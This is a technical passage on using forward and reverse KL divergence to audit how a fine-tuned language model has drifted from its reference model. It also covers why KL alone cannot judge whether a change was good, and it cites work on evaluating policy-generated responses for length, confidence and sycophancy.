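Forward KL is useful for finding behaviours that the model has lost. If the reference model refuses a request 90% of the time and the policy refuses it 0.1% of the time, the reverse KL is about 2.3 nats and the forward KL is about 5.9. An auditor can estimate the forward KL from saved reference responses by computing how likely the policy is to produce them. A KL figure in either direction means little without the reference checkpoint, the prompts, the number of samples and the typical response length.

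An auditor also can't judge from KL whether a change was good. Learning to refuse a dangerous request can produce the same KL as learning to comply with it. A very large KL may indicate a bug, but a moderate one is compatible with almost any kind of behaviour.

To judge the change, an auditor has to examine what the new model writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that an auditor can't always tell from scores on a fixed set of responses whether removing a reward model's bias worked, moved the problem elsewhere or made the responses worse, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response in the set. They propose evaluating responses that the optimized policy generates and tracking several features at once, such as length, confidence and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. An auditor can use the same responses to estimate the reverse KL.
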